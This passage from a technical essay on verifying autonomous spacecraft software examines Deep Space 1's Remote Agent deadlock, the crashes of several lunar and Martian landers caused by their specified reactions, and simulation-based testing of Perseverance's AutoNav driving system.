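This division of labour, with slow planning for the day's activities and quick reactions for faults, resembles the hybrids that Chapman had dismissed in 1989. The ordinary flight software also provided conventional protection underneath Remote Agent. It could shut Remote Agent down with one command, and would do so if a fault lasted too long. The team set Remote Agent's alarm thresholds slightly lower than the flight software's, so that Remote Agent had the first chance to respond. This arrangement is close to runtime assurance, and it relied on the kind of specified reaction that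 Remote Agent was meant to improve on.

### Testing plans that nobody had written

Deep Space 1's managers originally intended Remote Agent to control the entire spacecraft. In 1997 they reduced it to an experiment lasting at most six days, with control of the camera, the ion engine, the probe's orientation and a few switches.

The team prepared a 12-hour scenario, in which the spacecraft would carry out a plan made on the ground, and a six-day scenario with planning on board. In March 1999 the project limited thrusting to 12 hours and ruled out switching the camera off after each use because of worries about temperature. The team responded with a two-day scenario. All the scenarios included simulated faults, which engineers produced by feeding the program false sensor readings.

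The testers could not test every plan that Remote Agent might produce, so they took the scenario they expected to fly and varied its goals, the timing of faults and the replies from the flight software. They did most runs on cheap simulators, which could complete the six-day scenario in under an hour. The best replica of the spacecraft's hardware ran in real time, and other Deep Space 1 teams also needed it.

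| Test platform | Tests | Repeated for |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations, planner only | 269 | 6 software releases |
| Low-fidelity simulators | More than 300 | 6 releases |
| Real flight software, simulated hardware | 10 | 1 release |
| Real flight software, spare flight hardware | 10 | 2 releases |
| Deep Space 1's main testbed | 2 | Final release |

This comes to about 3,400 runs, fewer than 1% of them on flight hardware. The team argued that results would carry over because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with every platform. This argument is good for the logic of the plans but weaker for timing.

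The tests also needed an oracle, since there was no expected list of commands to compare with the output. According to Chien, the team automatically compared plans with a logical specification derived from the planner's model and ran checks derived from the flight rules. Flight rules are mostly prohibitions, such as not taking pictures while the engine is thrusting. Comparing a plan with the planner's own model can reveal a mistake in the search, but not an error in the model, because the specification would contain the same error. Flight rules are a more independent standard. Engineers responsible for each subsystem also read through the records of the expected scenarios.

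Most of the weaknesses that emerged late were in the choice of variations. The testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. The shorter scenario also removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to revise its choices far more often and sometimes ran out of time. The test generator had covered combinations of two quantities, but one such failure occurred only for particular combinations of three: the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time left before the next photographs.

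The team had too little time to rebuild the test suite, so it concentrated on when the planner might have to restart after a fault. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Engineers who knew the model identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs. They also indicated that planning would fail for about 0.5% of starting times, or about 14 minutes of the two days, so the team prepared a procedure for such a failure. The method reduced the number of tests by a factor of nearly 2,000, but it depended on the engineers having found every change in the plan's structure.

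By then the team was also reluctant to fix the bugs it found. From January 1999 a review board had to approve every change, and it turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. A changed program would have needed thorough retesting, so the board often preferred to leave a bug in place and restrict the scenario to avoid it.

### The flight

An unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode on 6 May, and the recovery took much of the time set aside for the experiment. The project agreed to skip the 12-hour rehearsal and go straight to the two-day scenario. At 11:04 California time on 17 May, a signal confirmed that the scenario had begun.

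The planner immediately began revising its choices much more often than it had in a ground test the day before, which worried its developers. The spacecraft held a different file of target asteroids from the one used in the test, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. Later, when a simulated fault kept the camera switch from turning off, the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. The spacecraft turned towards its asteroids, took pictures and started the ion engine.

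At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off as planned. The program was running and the spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The engineers queried it through its low-level commands and then ended the run, which had achieved about 70% of the objectives.

The team found the cause that afternoon and wrote a fix. Within about ten hours they also designed and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. The project accepted the new scenario but rejected the fix, because the team had not tested it enough and the fault was unlikely to recur in so short a run. Remote Agent ran again on Friday 21 May with the known defect.

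On Friday the defect did not reappear, but a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. Remote Agent could have avoided this error if the flight software had repeated its reports periodically. The team had known about this weakness and had considered it outside the scope of the experiment. The error was harmless, and Space Daily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* explains that the test objectives did not require Friday's thrusting because Remote Agent had started the engine earlier in the week.

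Bernard and colleagues report that the two runs together met all the validation objectives. According to JPL, Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares two of them to a car's engine warning light, which can mean a bad engine or a bad light. Remote Agent distinguished a failed device from a failed sensor, and it switched to another set of thrusters when one was stuck. These results are good evidence that a program can diagnose faults from a model and plan around them. They provide much less evidence about how it would perform in unknown environments, because the engineers had chosen the faults and modelled the components, and the spacecraft met no unexpected conditions in interplanetary space.

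Accounts differ on how long the experiment lasted. Chien gives about 48 hours over two periods, while *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) gives a combined 24. According to the validation report, Remote Agent was switched on from 5 a.m. on 17 May to 7 p.m. on 18 May, and from 7:15 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. on 21 May, about 44 hours in total. But in the first period, only about 20 hours passed between the confirmed start and the discovery that the executive had stopped. Adding the six hours on 21 May gives about 26. The 48-hour figure is therefore close to the time Remote Agent was switched on, and the 24-hour figure probably refers to the time it was in control.

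### The deadlock

The executive ran several threads, parts of a program that take turns on the processor. Two of them had a race condition, meaning the result depended on which reached a certain point first. In one order, they deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

NASA researchers had found the same pattern of error in another part of the executive two years earlier. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe a thread that guards against conflicts between the executive's records and the state of the spacecraft. It is supposed to sleep until something changes, and the error unfolds as follows:

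1. The thread checks the records and finds them consistent.
2. It looks at a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, another thread takes over the processor. Something changes, and the program sends the wake-up signal.
4. The first thread resumes where it left off and goes to sleep, having missed the signal.

The code that failed in flight lacked a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. Putting the final check of the counter and the decision to sleep inside one fixes the bug.

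The researchers had found the 1997 error with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which events can occur in a simplified model of the software. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Each search took 20 seconds or less, and they found five errors. The model did not include the part of the executive that later failed in flight.

Ordinary testing had little chance of finding the fault. It never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level tests, although the two threads had raced thousands of times. If the bad order came up once in 10,000 races, for example, a team that ran 3,000 races would have a 74% chance of never seeing it. No one could have listed the possible orders by hand either, because two threads of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

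In Jackson and Zave's terms, the environment assumptions held, but the machine failed to meet its specification. The deadlock therefore doesn't show that goals are a poor way to command a spacecraft in unfamiliar surroundings, or that the planner misjudged anything. A conventional multithreaded program can have the same defect.

Even so, the method used to test command sequences could not have caught the fault. If engineers had tested Monday's plan on the ground as they would a sequence, they would have found every command correct, including the one to turn off the engine, because the fault was in the software that issued the commands. Goal-based commanding requires more of this software than a timed list does. Bernard and colleagues concede that they had focused formal testing on the models of the spacecraft and tested the general-purpose programs mainly as a side effect. They recommend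 using formal methods to prove the logic of those programs, a cost that later missions could share by reusing them.

Chien points out that model checking also has limits, because someone must write the formal specification, which may be wrong, and complete searches are often too large to run.

### Task networks and the CADRE rovers

Goal-based commanding spread slowly after Deep Space 1. From 2004 to 2017, NASA operated its Earth Observing One satellite mainly through planning software. Chien reports that the developers reviewed more than 80 ways incorrect operations could harm the satellite, and built the system in layers that could each enforce the flight rules. Hobbs and colleagues note that in 2018 and 2019 ASTERIA, a small space telescope, demonstrated a task network in place of timed command sequences.

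A task network lists tasks and the conditions under which each may run. It is also the basis of CADRE, a NASA mission with three small rovers and a base station that was due to land on the Moon in 2025 or 2026. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators send the rovers the boundary of an unknown region. The rovers must observe every part they can reach and classify it as traversable or as an obstacle. This mission-level requirement has a usable test oracle because testers can compare the finished map with the ground.

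Each task in CADRE's network has a command, an expected duration, constraints and predicted effects on battery charge and temperature. The four rovers elect a leader, normally the one with the most thermal and electrical margin, which schedules tasks for all of them. If the leader fails, another rover takes over within about ten seconds. Each rover also checks its own constraints and rejects any task that would violate them, so a plan based on old information should delay the work rather than damage a rover.

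The designers accepted a crude environment model because the rovers would replan often. A rover's processor heats up quickly at the start of a drive and more slowly after about two minutes, but the planner assumes a constant rate. Simulations suggested that a better model would help only slightly compared with more frequent replanning from the measured temperature. Frequent replanning makes K easier to satisfy, since the predictions only have to be accurate enough until the next plan. This approach works for temperature because the rover can measure it and stop in time.

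For the first tests of planning and execution together, engineers drew up a grid of six kinds of task and five ways a task can turn out: as expected, starting late, running late, ending early or failing. They judged 22 of the 30 combinations relevant and simulated each one, checking that the planner and the rover's own controller responded properly. The grid is small because it classifies events by their effect on the schedule. A drive can run late because of a boulder, soft ground or something nobody has imagined, and the planner's response to the delay can be the same. But the grid doesn't cover failed tasks that are reported as successful, which would leave the planner with false information, as happened to Remote Agent on its second run.

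Later tests used real machines. Development rovers explored outdoor areas at JPL measuring from 6 by 6 metres to 22 by 13 metres, with varying numbers of rocks and craters, and sometimes at night to produce harsh shadows. In formation tests, they drove to goals 6 to 20 metres away. When one rover could not follow its assigned path, all of them stopped and the leader planned again, as intended. The flight rovers stood still in a cleanroom while they cycled between waking and sleeping for more than nine hours. Unlike the outdoor tests, the cleanroom tests used all four machines and the full set of sensors.

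Rabideau and colleagues give the sizes of the test areas but not the number of drives or the success rate, so the results show that the functions work but not how reliably. No test combined rough ground, the complete flight hardware and lunar conditions. This gap matters most for radio contact, which obstacles and disturbed lunar soil may weaken. If a message telling the other rovers to stop arrives late, they will keep driving without coordination until they receive it. The designers suspect that any system with communication delays will have this problem to some degree.

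## Landers that reacted as specified and crashed

Unlike CADRE's rovers, a lander can't stop halfway down to measure and plan again. It has only minutes to land, and on Mars the radio delay rules out help from Earth. Engineers therefore give landers a chain of command-reaction requirements, such as opening the parachute at a set deceleration, releasing it at a set altitude and stopping the engines near the ground. Two landers, lost in 2016 and 2023, carried out such reactions as specified and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second.

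### Schiaparelli, 2016

Schiaparelli was a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA) to demonstrate a Mars landing before a larger mission. According to The Planetary Society's *ExoMars*, the lander was supposed to release its parachute 1.2 km above the ground and start its thrusters a second later. The thrusters would have fired for about 30 seconds and stopped two metres above the ground, and a crushable structure would have absorbed the final drop.

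The lander calculated its altitude from two instruments. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the software added up these rates to track its attitude, the direction it was pointing. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. The software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt to get the altitude, so an error in attitude caused an error in altitude.

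*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of an inquiry chaired by ESA's inspector general, gives the sequence of events in the loss of Schiaparelli on 19 October 2016. At 14:45:23 Universal Time, when the lander was travelling at about twice the speed of sound, its deceleration reached the value that triggered the parachute. *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* (Spaceflight101, 2017) puts the altitude at 12 km. The parachute inflated in about a second, as predicted, and the lander began swinging beneath it about 2.5 times a second. About 0.2 seconds after the peak load, the lander was rotating faster than its IMU could measure.

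The IMU then set a flag to report saturation, meaning that a reading had reached the top of its range. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. The flag stayed set for about one second, according to an early ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). By the end of that second, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, which implied that the lander was hanging almost upside down. The engineers had expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds. At the same rate of growth, the error after 15 milliseconds would have been about 2.5 degrees.

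The swinging soon died down. The front heat shield dropped away on a timer at 14:46:03, and the radar came on at 14:46:19 and gave good readings. But the software was now multiplying them by a negative number, the cosine of an angle greater than 90 degrees. For a radar distance of 3.7 km, a simplified calculation gives an altitude of 3.7 × cos 165° = −3.6 km, far below the surface of Mars.

The software detected that the radar and the IMU disagreed. Its designers had programmed it to use the radar anyway if the disagreement lasted more than five seconds, because landing without radar was impossible. They had considered only radar faults, so the software kept interpreting the radar readings with the wrong attitude estimate. It began using those readings to control the descent at 14:46:46.

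The computed altitude was already below the release limit, so the lander dropped its parachute and back shell at 14:46:49. The thrusters started at 14:46:51 and stopped three seconds later, as soon as their control logic allowed. The shutdown rule used the lander's energy, which per kilogram is gh + v²/2, where g is Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²), h is altitude and v is speed. With the computed altitude at −3.6 km, the first term is about −13,000 joules, so the total would be positive only at speeds above 160 m/s. The lander was slower than that even when it hit the ground at 14:47:28, at about 150 m/s. As it fell, it switched on its surface instruments, which returned one packet of data, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

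Written as requirements, the reactions and their environment assumptions were as follows.

| Specified reaction | Environment assumption | When it became false |
|---|---|---|
| While the saturation flag is set, use the IMU's maximum rate as the rotation rate | The lander never rotates that fast, or does so for only a few milliseconds | About 14:45:24, just after the parachute inflated |
| If the radar and IMU disagree for more than 5 seconds, use the radar with the current attitude estimate | The attitude estimate is correct, so the radar must be at fault | About 14:45:24, though it had no effect until the radar came on |
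| When the computed altitude is below the limit, release the parachute and back shell | The computed altitude is close to the true altitude | 14:46:19, when the radar came on |
| When the computed energy is below the threshold, stop the thrusters | The computed altitude is close to the true altitude | 14:46:19 |

ESA software specialists examined the program after the crash and concluded that it had performed as expected. It even reproduced a sign error from an incomplete requirement, although the sign made no difference because a 165-degree error would have been equally bad in either direction.

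Before the flight, engineers simulated the whole landing on a computer many times under varied conditions. The simulator did not include the rapid changes in a parachute's area as it inflates at supersonic speed. The inquiry found that these changes alone could explain the fast rotation. The engineers also had a test bench with real electronics, but it could not feed simulated motion to the IMU. When the IMU was delivered, nobody measured how long its saturation flag lasted, and nobody tested its behaviour under saturation afterwards.

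### Hakuto-R, 2023

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023, Japan time. The lander began its descent at 00:40 from an altitude of about 100 km and was due to land at about 01:43 (ispace, 2023). The lander estimated its altitude from an IMU and corrected the estimate with a laser range finder. According to SpaceNews, the two had agreed.

On its way to a site inside Atlas Crater, the lander passed over the crater's rim, a cliff about 3 km high. As the ground dropped beneath it, the range finder correctly reported a sharp rise in altitude. The reading differed so much from the estimated altitude that the software classified the range finder as faulty and ignored its readings from then on. ispace's announcement doesn't include the threshold for this filter.

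At the scheduled landing time, the lander's estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km up. ispace doesn't explain why the final error was larger than the height of the cliff. Some of it may have been drift, since an IMU's errors accumulate when no other sensor corrects them. The lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as it should have been just before touchdown. At that speed it would have needed at least 83 minutes to reach the ground, but it ran out of fuel long before that and fell. A 5 km fall on the Moon ends at about 127 m/s, which fits ispace's estimate of more than 100 m/s.

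The specified reaction was for the software to ignore the range finder when the measured altitude differed from the estimate by more than a set amount. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had chosen this "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The environment assumption was that the ground along the route would never rise or fall enough to cause such a difference, so a large one had to mean a broken sensor. That assumption became false when the lander crossed the rim.

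The assumption had been reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after its February 2021 critical design review, the formal check of the finished design. Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that the company settled on Atlas only a month before the December 2022 launch. In the notation of Jackson and Zave, the new site changed K while S stayed the same, and nobody checked that R still followed. The company had run many simulated landings, but The Hill's *Crash of private Japanese moon lander blamed on software, last-minute location switch* reports that the simulations did not include the new site's terrain. The American firm Draper developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because the fault lay in the requirements it had given Draper.

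The two teams made opposite choices about which source to use when a distance sensor and an internal estimate disagree. Schiaparelli's designers kept the radar, and Hakuto-R's rejected the range finder. In both cases the distance sensor was right. The designers had decided in advance which source would be wrong, and neither lander could change that decision in flight.

### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

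NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, probably because its engines shut down 40 metres above the ground. The review board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, traces this to a sentence missing from the software requirements. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the explanation is less certain than for the other two landers. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found the evidence compelling but could not rule out other causes.

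Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could produce a false signal. In tests, the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. Because the readings were 10 milliseconds apart, a signal longer than 10 milliseconds could produce two positive readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would.

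The system requirements required the software to begin reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant. As a safeguard, the software was not to use the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). Engineers copied the first requirement into the software requirements but left out the safeguard.

The resulting program could record a touchdown when the legs unfolded and keep the record for about a minute. At 40 metres it checked for broken sensors by looking for any that still signalled contact. The false signal had ended by then, so every sensor passed. The program then found a recorded touchdown from a healthy sensor and stopped the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 m/s and would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s (√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40)).

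The engineers had several chances to find the fault. A test in June 1997 recorded the false signal two weeks before a review of the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown code running, but technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the deployment. The fault was discovered during work on a later lander, when a test engineer pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, released it and saw the engines shut down prematurely. One more line of code, which clears the old record, fixes the fault.

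Unlike the builders of Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R, this project's engineers knew the relevant fact and had a requirement meant to deal with it. "Do not use the sensors above 40 metres" is a prohibition that is easy to write and test. JPL's reviewers concluded that a test of this requirement could have caught the problem. The case therefore supports handling specified reactions more carefully, but it is little evidence about unknown environments. It also supports stating a requirement's purpose, because the original sentence did not mention false signals and a reader could not tell what would happen if the requirement were dropped.

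### Would better simulation have been enough?

An engineer could argue that all three losses came from ordinary mistakes that better simulation would have caught, and that they reveal no problem specific to unknown environments. There is considerable support for this view in the inquiries.

NASA specialists simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with a more detailed model for the inquiry, and a significant number of runs exceeded the range of the inertial measurement unit. Wind-tunnel tests and earlier NASA missions had shown similar motion, so the board concluded that its saturation was to be expected. The project's own simulations had produced one case of more than 150 degrees per second, but nobody examined how the lander would behave in worse conditions. The project was short of money throughout, and pressure to meet the 2016 launch date encouraged shortcuts in fault handling.

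The objection is strongest for Hakuto-R. The rim of Atlas Crater was already known, and a simulated descent over the real terrain would very probably have triggered the filter. The objection is also right that Mars Polar Lander was an ordinary failure, though a simulation would have helped only if someone had told the simulation's programmers about the false signal. Repeating the 1998 test might have been enough to catch the problem.

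For Schiaparelli the answer is less clear, because its engineers did simulate the landing, using a method that Tolker-Nielsen calls state of the art. Running the simulator more often would not have helped, because the model left out the changes in the parachute's area, just as the cliff robot's calculation left out the angle of the edge. The team had to learn that something was missing before it could build a better simulation. A parachute test that the project had cancelled would not have revealed the problem either, because the test would have been subsonic and the violent motion occurs at supersonic speeds.

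The project did not know how the parachute would behave, but others in the field, including NASA, did, so the board recommended asking NASA to review the parachute model for the next mission. This remedy works only when someone else has already met the problem. The board also found that if the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the lander would probably have landed safely, and nobody would have discovered the other weaknesses. A safe landing would have seemed to confirm the parachute model.

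In addition to better models, the board recommended software that could cope with any motion during parachute deployment and check its own results for impossible values. For example, altitude cannot be negative, and a lander whose radar is receiving echoes from the ground cannot be pointing at the sky. Such checks can reveal an error whatever its cause. The board believed that Schiaparelli might still have landed after its attitude estimate went wrong, for instance by using the radar to work out its tilt. But the engineers would have had to design a backup landing method in advance, because detecting an impossible altitude does not provide the correct one.

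Checks also rely on assumptions about the environment. The board's list includes comparing the altitude with its value a second earlier and with a timeline prepared before the flight. Hakuto-R's filter was a similar check, and it rejected a correct reading. Altitude can change suddenly when a lander passes over a cliff, so engineers have to reconsider a check for sudden changes whenever they change the landing site. They can rely on a check for negative altitude at any site, because a negative altitude is impossible over any terrain.

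### The loss of Resilience in 2025

After losing Hakuto-R, ispace promised more specific terrain simulations and, according to Quartz, an earlier choice of landing site. Its second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025 for a different reason. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports that ispace traced the crash to the range finder's hardware and found no fault in the software or propulsion system. The range finder gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile above the ground. Universe Today's *HAKUTO-R Mission 2's Crash was Caused by its Laser Range Finder* reports that engineers suspected the instrument had deteriorated during the flight.

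By then the lander had too little room to slow down. Its last data showed it 193 metres up and moving at 42 m/s, according to Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing*. If all that speed was downward, stopping in the remaining distance would have required the engines to cancel lunar gravity and also provide a net deceleration of v²/(2d) = 42²/(2 × 193), or about 4.6 m/s².

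This case weakens the pattern because a component failed and the software did not contribute to the crash. It also shows that the first lander's designers were right to worry about range finders. If they had responded to the 2023 crash with a rule to trust the range finder in every disagreement, they would only have replaced one assumption with another.

### Designing from failures: Chandrayaan-3

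India's space agency, ISRO, made broader changes after its Chandrayaan-2 lander crashed on the Moon in September 2019. S. Somanath, then its chairman, described them publicly in July 2023, shortly before the launch of Chandrayaan-3. He said Chandrayaan-2's five engines had produced more thrust than expected, so errors in its path had grown larger than the designers had allowed for. The lander needed to turn quickly to correct them, but the software limited its turn rate because nobody had expected it to need a higher one. It was also aiming for an area only 500 metres square, and it sped up to get there when it was already close to the ground.

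The lander was required to correct its course by turning towards the site, at no more than the set rate. Engineers assumed that the engines would perform close to predictions, so any correction would be small. According to the Indian government's account to parliament in November 2019, the descent went as planned down to an altitude of 7.4 km. In the next phase the lander slowed more than intended, and it began the following phase outside the conditions it was designed for.

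Somanath called the new approach "failure-based design", in contrast to the "success-based design" of Chandrayaan-2. Engineers considered how sensors, engines, algorithms and calculations might fail, and looked for ways to land safely in each case. They also designed the lander to tolerate a wider range of conditions. They enlarged the landing area to 4 by 2.5 km, about 40 times its former size, and the lander could come down anywhere within it if it could not reach the preferred point. It carried more fuel, and its legs could withstand a touchdown at 3 m/s instead of 2. Extra solar panels would supply power even if it landed facing an unplanned direction.

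The larger landing area changed R, because the lander no longer had to reach one small site. The extra fuel and stronger legs let it meet R under a weaker K, which allowed larger errors in speed and position. Like CADRE's response to a late drive, these margins work whatever the cause, including causes that nobody thought to put on the list of possible failures. But margins of this size would not have saved Schiaparelli or Hakuto-R, whose computed altitudes were wrong by kilometres. Their designers would have needed to ask what would happen if the altitude estimate was wrong and the distance sensor was right.

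Chandrayaan-3 landed successfully on 23 August 2023. The public evidence about its redesign is weaker than the evidence about Schiaparelli because it comes mainly from ISRO's own chairman. Mehta notes that ISRO released so little data about the 2019 crash that NASA took three months to find the debris. One successful landing also cannot show which changes mattered. If the engines and sensors performed as predicted that day, a lander with narrower margins might have landed safely too.

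## Perseverance: making "drive safely across unseen terrain" testable

Unlike a lander, a rover can stop and wait for instructions. NASA's Perseverance, a six-wheeled rover that landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021, depends on this ability. On long drives its operators use goal-based commanding, in which the rover finds its own way between a series of destinations over ground that nobody has seen up close. Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance* reports that the rover had covered 45.22 km by 11 October 2026, more than any other vehicle on another world.

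### From a science goal to numbers

Scientists wanted the rover to explore widely and collect rocks for a possible return to Earth. To turn this into engineering requirements, the project invented a typical mission. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes this mission, in which the rover visits two regions, each a kilometre wide, and drives 12 km in 85 sols (Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes). The rover therefore has to average 141 metres per sol.

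Curiosity, an older rover with almost the same wheels and suspension, typically managed about 28 metres. It could avoid hazards by itself, but it averaged only 11.3 metres per hour with hazard avoidance and slip measurement both running. At that speed, 141 metres would have taken about 12.5 hours, which is longer than any sol allows for driving. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes Perseverance's fastest month of travel, when cold motors, low sun and radio sessions limited the time available for driving to at most 4.25 hours per sol.

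A distance target is meaningless without a description of the ground. The project used cumulative fractional area (CFA), the share of the surface that rocks cover, which scientists can estimate from orbit. Curiosity had driven mostly on terrain with a CFA of 7% or less. Several candidate landing sites for the new rover had continuous areas with a CFA of 10 to 15%, and *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives values of up to 15–20% for Jezero. The engineers concluded that the rover had to drive itself across terrain with more rock cover than Curiosity could handle.

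*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry et al., 2020) classifies test terrain by rock cover (CFA) and slope. Terrain is benign if its CFA is at most 7% and its slope is at most 15 degrees, and complex if it exceeds either limit.

These figures describe a population of terrains, not the positions of particular rocks or the rover's reactions to them. Engineers can generate as many terrains from that population as they like and count how many the rover crosses. The figures also state the environment assumption in a form that someone can check against orbital images. However, McHenry and colleagues call them mobility objectives and give no required probability of reaching the destination, so the test has no pass mark.

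### How AutoNav chooses a path

Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, repeats the following cycle. The numbers are the default settings in Abcouwer and colleagues' tests.

1. Two cameras on the mast photograph the ground, and a dedicated processor compares the pictures to calculate the distance to each point.
2. The software adds these points to a height map centred on the rover. From this it derives a coarser cost map of tilt and roughness. Slopes that are too steep have infinite cost, and so do keep-out zones, which are areas that operators have told the rover to avoid.
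3. The software lists candidate paths. The rover cannot steer while it is moving, so each path consists of a turn on the spot followed by two three-metre arcs. With 14 possible turns and 11 possible curves for each arc, there are 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths.
4. It ranks them by driving time, the cost of the terrain and the estimated cost of the remaining journey.
5. Starting with the best-ranked path, it checks at regular intervals whether the wheels, suspension and body would stay within their limits. It keeps checking paths up to a set amount of work, then chooses the cheapest one that has passed.
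6. The rover drives the first metre of an arc, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, and starts again with new pictures.

If no path passes, the drive ends and people on Earth decide what to do. NASA's *Computer Simulation of Perseverance's First Autonav Drive* shows the candidate arcs in different colours. The software rejected some because the rover's belly might have caught on the ground, and others because they led onto terrain the rover had not yet seen.

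The drive's safety depends mainly on step 5, which uses an algorithm called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Curiosity's software treats the rover as a disk that must stay clear of every hazard, so the rover cannot drive over a rock even when the rock is low enough to pass underneath. McHenry and colleagues found that this reduced the chance of finding a 100-metre path through terrain with 15% CFA to nearly zero. Calculating exactly how six wheels on a hinged suspension will settle on rough ground takes too long on the rover's processor, so ACE calculates the worst case instead. For each wheel, it draws a box around every place where the wheel might touch the ground and finds the highest and lowest points in the box. It then combines these extremes to find the greatest possible tilt and the smallest possible clearance.

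In a simplified example with invented figures, two wheels sit 2 metres apart on an axle. Relative to a reference level, the ground in the left wheel's box lies between 0 and 20 cm, and the ground in the right wheel's box between −10 and 10 cm. The height difference is at most 30 cm, so the axle can tilt by at most arcsin(0.3/2), or about 8.6 degrees. The real tilt will probably be smaller, and it cannot be larger if the map is right and the wheels stay inside their boxes.

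ACE will therefore reject some safe paths, but it should never accept an unsafe one. Otsu and colleagues tolerate the first kind of error but not the second, because nobody can go to Mars to repair a rover. ACE enforces prohibitions (never exceed this tilt, never let the belly touch the ground) and leaves the choice of route to the rest of the software. Because the check is small and fixed, engineers can verify it, which they could not do for a list of reactions to every arrangement of rocks.

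The main threat to the second condition is slip, which can carry a wheel out of its box. AutoNav makes the boxes larger on slopes, using a model of how much the rover is likely to slip, and larger again for points further along the path. The extra size is a margin for slip, which the engineers knew about but could not predict exactly.

### Testing on invented terrain

The team began developing AutoNav before most of the rover's new flight software existed, so it built a separate simulator. *A ROS-based Simulator for Testing the Enhanced Autonomous Navigation* (Toupet, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2020) describes how the simulator generated varied terrains that resembled the candidate landing sites. The simulator also modelled how the rover would settle and slip, and what its cameras would see.

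Abcouwer and colleagues used it to compare AutoNav with possible improvements. In each trial the rover had to reach a goal 80 metres away. A trial succeeded if the rover arrived before time ran out, without violating a safety limit or reaching a point where it could find no path. This test oracle works for any route, so nobody has to specify the rover's turns in advance.

The study tested seven versions of the software, running 780 trials of each on complex terrain and giving less weight to terrains that are less likely to occur on Mars. The original version's success rate was 69.9%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Across all seven versions, every failure was a timeout or a lack of feasible paths, and none occurred because the rover violated a safety limit.

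Reporting both results was important because a rover that never moved would have a perfect safety record. The success rate shows how much the caution reduces driving.

Testing every combination of conditions was impractical. In an earlier series of rover simulations, JPL engineers could run 1,000 tests in about two and a half hours on a supercomputer. At that rate, testing ten values for each of eight quantities, such as slope, slippage and starting direction, would have meant 100 million combinations and taken 28 years. Random sampling avoids this problem because the margin of error depends on the number of trials, regardless of how many quantities vary. But the resulting percentage applies only to the mixture of terrains the engineers sampled, and only if the simulator includes the conditions that matter, which Schiaparelli's simulator did not.

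Tests on real machines covered part of this gap. Otsu and colleagues compared ACE's limits with the behaviour of hardware as well as simulations. Engineers also drove Scarecrow, a test version of Curiosity, on sand dunes and based AutoNav's first tilt limit of 16 degrees on its worst performance there.

### Forecast and result

In March 2022 the project sent Perseverance to an ancient river delta about 5 km away by the safest route, with as little science on the way as possible. Planners forecast 22 drives averaging 218 metres of progress. The rover needed 24, averaging 201 metres, and AutoNav planned 94.8% of the distance. Rankin and colleagues attribute the two extra drives to a software restart and a detour for a radar experiment. Including sols without driving, the rover averaged 163 metres per sol, more than the 141 in the project's scenario.

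| What ended the drive | Number of drives |
|---|---|
| A scheduled radio session | 13 |
| The Sun getting too low for the cameras | 8 |
| Planned science pictures | 1 |
| An unexpected software restart | 1 |
| No safe path | 1 |

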